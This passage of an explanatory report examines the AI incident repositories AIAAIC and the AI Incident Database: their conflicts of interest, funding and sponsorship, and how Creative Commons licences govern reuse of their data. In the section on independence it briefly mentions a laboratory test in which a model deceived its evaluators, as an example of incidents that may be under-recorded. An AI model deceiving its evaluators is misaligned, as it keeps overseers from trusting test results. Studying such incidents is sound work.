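Pownall's outside interests matter more than the volunteers' because he probably decides what goes into the repository. AIAAIC grew out of his professional interest in reputational risk, and in 2021 it promoted the collection as a source for "incident response and crisis plans", which communications consultants sell.

It is unclear whether Pownall does paid work of this kind now, or for whom. If he does, he could have a reason to treat a client leniently or to publicise a potential client's failures. There is no evidence that he has done either. Confidentiality might prevent him from publishing a list of clients, but AIAAIC could require someone else to edit any entry about a company that has paid the managing editor in the past two years. It would need a second editor to do this.

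### Independence and opinion

An organisation can refuse corporate money and support no political party but still have strong views on policy. In 2021, AIAAIC called itself "nonpartisan" in a text that also argued for more openness about algorithms.

In their March 2025 opinion piece, Pownall and Kanayama call for laws that require transparency in automated decisions, protect people from automated discrimination and enforce accountability in finance, healthcare and criminal justice. They also want independent bodies to monitor AI harms as they happen. They support long-term research on existential risk as long as it doesn't overshadow urgent concerns, and they blame media hype about superintelligence for drawing attention away from everyday harms.

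These views take a side in a real dispute, though not a party-political one. Someone who thinks future AI systems could kill everyone would say Pownall and Kanayama have their priorities backwards. The taxonomy paper takes a similar position. It aims to "put more power in the hands of civil society organisations" and acknowledges that "taxonomies are political projects", yet it also describes incident databases as a source of impartial data for journalists.

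These positions are compatible if every entry is accurate. The choice of entries is the greater danger, because a volunteer who believes people neglect present harms will probably look harder for a discriminatory hiring tool than for a laboratory test in which a model deceived its evaluators.

There is some evidence that AIAAIC's coverage is good, at least on privacy. For *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023), researchers collected 15 privacy incidents from social media posts, academic literature and other sources, then looked for them in the repository. They found 13, and for the other two they found very similar cases involving different products. With such a small sample, the true coverage could easily be as low as 60%. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* compared the repository with the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents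 Monitor, and found that it included most of their AI incidents.

However, privacy is a present harm, so AIAAIC's editors would be looking for it. A harder test would be to collect 50 reports of dangerous behaviour by advanced models and count how many AIAAIC has recorded. Until someone does this, readers should be cautious about using the repository to compare present harms with warning signs of future ones.

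### How the AI Incident Database pays its way

The AI Incident Database (AIID) makes its finances and governance much easier to check. Its *About* page names three voting board members, an executive director and a lead editor. It also links to its parent organisation's Form 990, the return in which American tax-exempt organisations report their income, spending and senior staff's pay.

The board members have outside interests too. Patrick Hall is affiliated with consultancies that advise on fair lending and AI risk management, and Kristian Hammond founded a research centre funded by Underwriters Laboratories, a product safety organisation. These ties are at least as relevant as a job at Volkswagen, but readers can see and assess them.

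The database has had paid staff for several years. Schwartz (2022), in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*, listed eight full-time and part-time workers, four of them engineers. The undated *About* page lists the same four engineers under the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the UL Research Institutes, which provides "substantial support". One outside institute therefore seems to pay for much of the technical work. If the page is up to date, Sean McGregor is both the database's executive director and a director at that institute.

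The AIID still relies on one editor despite its funding. Daniel Atherton has 902 new incidents on its leaderboard, almost ten times as many as the next named person. If Atherton left, the board and the executive director would have the authority to hire a replacement, but it is unclear who would have that authority if Pownall left AIAAIC.

The AIID's costs are also rising. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) reports that users downloaded enough data in November 2025 to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times, and that traffic in December exceeded what its servers could handle for free. He doubts that philanthropy is a good way to pay for maintenance. He wants long-term support from the governance, risk and compliance industry, whose firms help other companies follow rules and avoid trouble. A one-year trial, led by the compliance company Trustible, offers sponsors early and guaranteed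 access to incident data, joint branding and "direct input into the development of the database".

Compliance firms are more likely to want the database to exaggerate the problem than to hide incidents, since alarming failures help them find customers. They might favor a very broad definition of an incident, for instance, or categories that match their products. Early access would also let them use data that volunteers helped to collect before others could. Direct input would be harmless if limited to requests for new software features, but not if it extended to the criteria for incidents. The AIID could reduce the risk by publishing its sponsorship agreements and keeping sponsors out of editorial decisions.

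If AIAAIC has no sponsors, it avoids this pressure, and using a spreadsheet avoids most hosting costs. But it has to work without engineers, paid editors or a routine second check of its entries. Government support is another option, and *AI incident monitoring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, judged the OECD's monitor so well resourced that extra funding might make no difference. But relying on governments may make it harder to record their failures.

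AIAAIC may well be freer from commercial pressure than the AIID. But outsiders can check the AIID's conflicts of interest, while they largely have to rely on AIAAIC's statements about its independence.

### What the licence allows

In August 2021 AIAAIC offered the repository under a Creative Commons attribution licence, but its announcement didn't include a version number. According to the front sheet, people can still use, copy, adapt and redistribute the data under terms on a linked page. It is unclear whether those terms are the same attribution licence, which version applies, or whether AIAAIC has added a share-alike condition. Anyone planning to rely on the data should read the linked terms and keep a dated copy.

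Version 4.0 of the attribution licence lets people copy and adapt the material for any purpose, including a commercial one, according to *License CC BY 4.0*, a page from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They must give credit, link to the licence and indicate any changes. They may not suggest that the licensor endorses them, or use legal terms or technical locks to stop others from doing what the licence permits.

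DataCons' *Licensing and Terms of Use*, for a database at King's College London, allows commercial use but adds a share-alike condition, which requires anyone who adapts the data to license the result "under identical terms". The licence covers only the data, and DataCons keeps the rights to its interface and code. AIAAIC may make a similar distinction, so permission to copy the spreadsheet doesn't necessarily extend to the website's design.

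Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so someone who downloaded the repository in 2021 can keep using that copy under the attribution licence, even if AIAAIC now applies stricter terms to new entries.

AIAAIC can only license material it has rights to, which excludes the news articles its entries link to. In Britain, unpaid contributors normally own the copyright in what they write unless they agree otherwise, so AIAAIC needs its volunteers' permission to license their text. A sentence in the volunteer sign-up form would be enough to get that permission.

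AIAAIC may withhold the premium data from everyone except premium members, because the ban on extra restrictions applies to people who receive licensed material and not to its owner. But if the attribution licence covers the impact data too, any premium member could legally publish it. AIAAIC would need separate membership terms to prevent this.

### A published study

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* is an example of how researchers can reuse the data under the licence. On 23 September 2024, its research team downloaded 622 reports of events from 2023 and 2024 and selected the 210 labelled as privacy or ethical issues. The team removed duplicates, checked for new cases every week until 1 November, and saved the full description of each case from AIAAIC's website. Two researchers then coded 202 incidents. The team posted the dataset and codebook online and released the paper under version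 4.0 of the attribution licence.

An attribution licence permits all of this. Anyone who shares a dataset like this one has to credit AIAAIC, link to its licence and say that they selected and recoded the entries. If AIAAIC's terms include share-alike, the dataset would probably have to carry the same licence, because it adapts AIAAIC's material. The paper could most likely keep its own licence, since reporting facts and quoting a few phrases doesn't make it an adaptation of the repository.

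Permission to copy everything was useful because AIAAIC's labels missed many relevant cases. The researchers read 20 random reports without a privacy or ethics label and found that 12 met their definitions. If the same proportion held for the other 400 or so unlabelled reports, about 250 more incidents would have qualified, more than the study analysed. The researchers saw similar patterns in the 12 to those in the labelled cases, and they analysed only the labelled ones. Anyone counting privacy incidents, however, would need to read the unlabelled entries too.

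### A paid product

Suppose a company wants to sell banks a service that warns them about failures in automated lending. It copies the relevant entries, adds its own severity scores and charges a subscription. Under an attribution licence, it can do this without asking or paying AIAAIC. It must tell customers where the entries came from and that it has changed them, and it can't advertise the service as approved by AIAAIC. The company can keep its scores proprietary, but it can't use its contract to stop customers from copying AIAAIC's original entries.

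Share-alike would make this business much less attractive. If the scores and entries together form an adapted database, the company would have to give its customers the same rights that AIAAIC gave it, and any customer could legally republish it all for free. The company might avoid this by keeping its scores in a separate product, though it should ask a lawyer whether the two are really separate. A bank that adapted the data only for its own staff would not have this problem, because share-alike applies when someone shares the adapted version.

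Calling itself "non-profit" doesn't prevent AIAAIC from doing any of this. The word describes how AIAAIC operates, whereas a non-commercial licence limits what other people may do with its data. The 2021 announcement combined non-profit status with an attribution licence and listed developing "risk-based products and services" among the repository's uses.

Actual bans on commercial use are usually explicit. ROSSA's *Repository Policies and Terms of Use*, for a research data repository at the University of Connecticut's medical campus, apply a licence with non-commercial and share-alike conditions and prohibit commercial use without a separate licence. A lending service would have to negotiate before using that data. A researcher also could not publish an adapted dataset combining it with share-alike data that allows commercial use, because each licence would require the combined dataset to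 carry that licence's terms.

A non-commercial condition may also restrict the use of material with generative AI, especially where prompts help to train commercial models, according to the University of Newcastle's *Materials shared under Creative Commons and other open licences*. A plain attribution licence has no such limit, but if the lending service had a chatbot that reproduced AIAAIC's descriptions, its answers would still have to credit AIAAIC.

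Open licensing also limits how AIAAIC can earn money. It can't expect the lending company to pay for entries that anyone may copy, so the impact data and topic collections are the main things it has left to sell.
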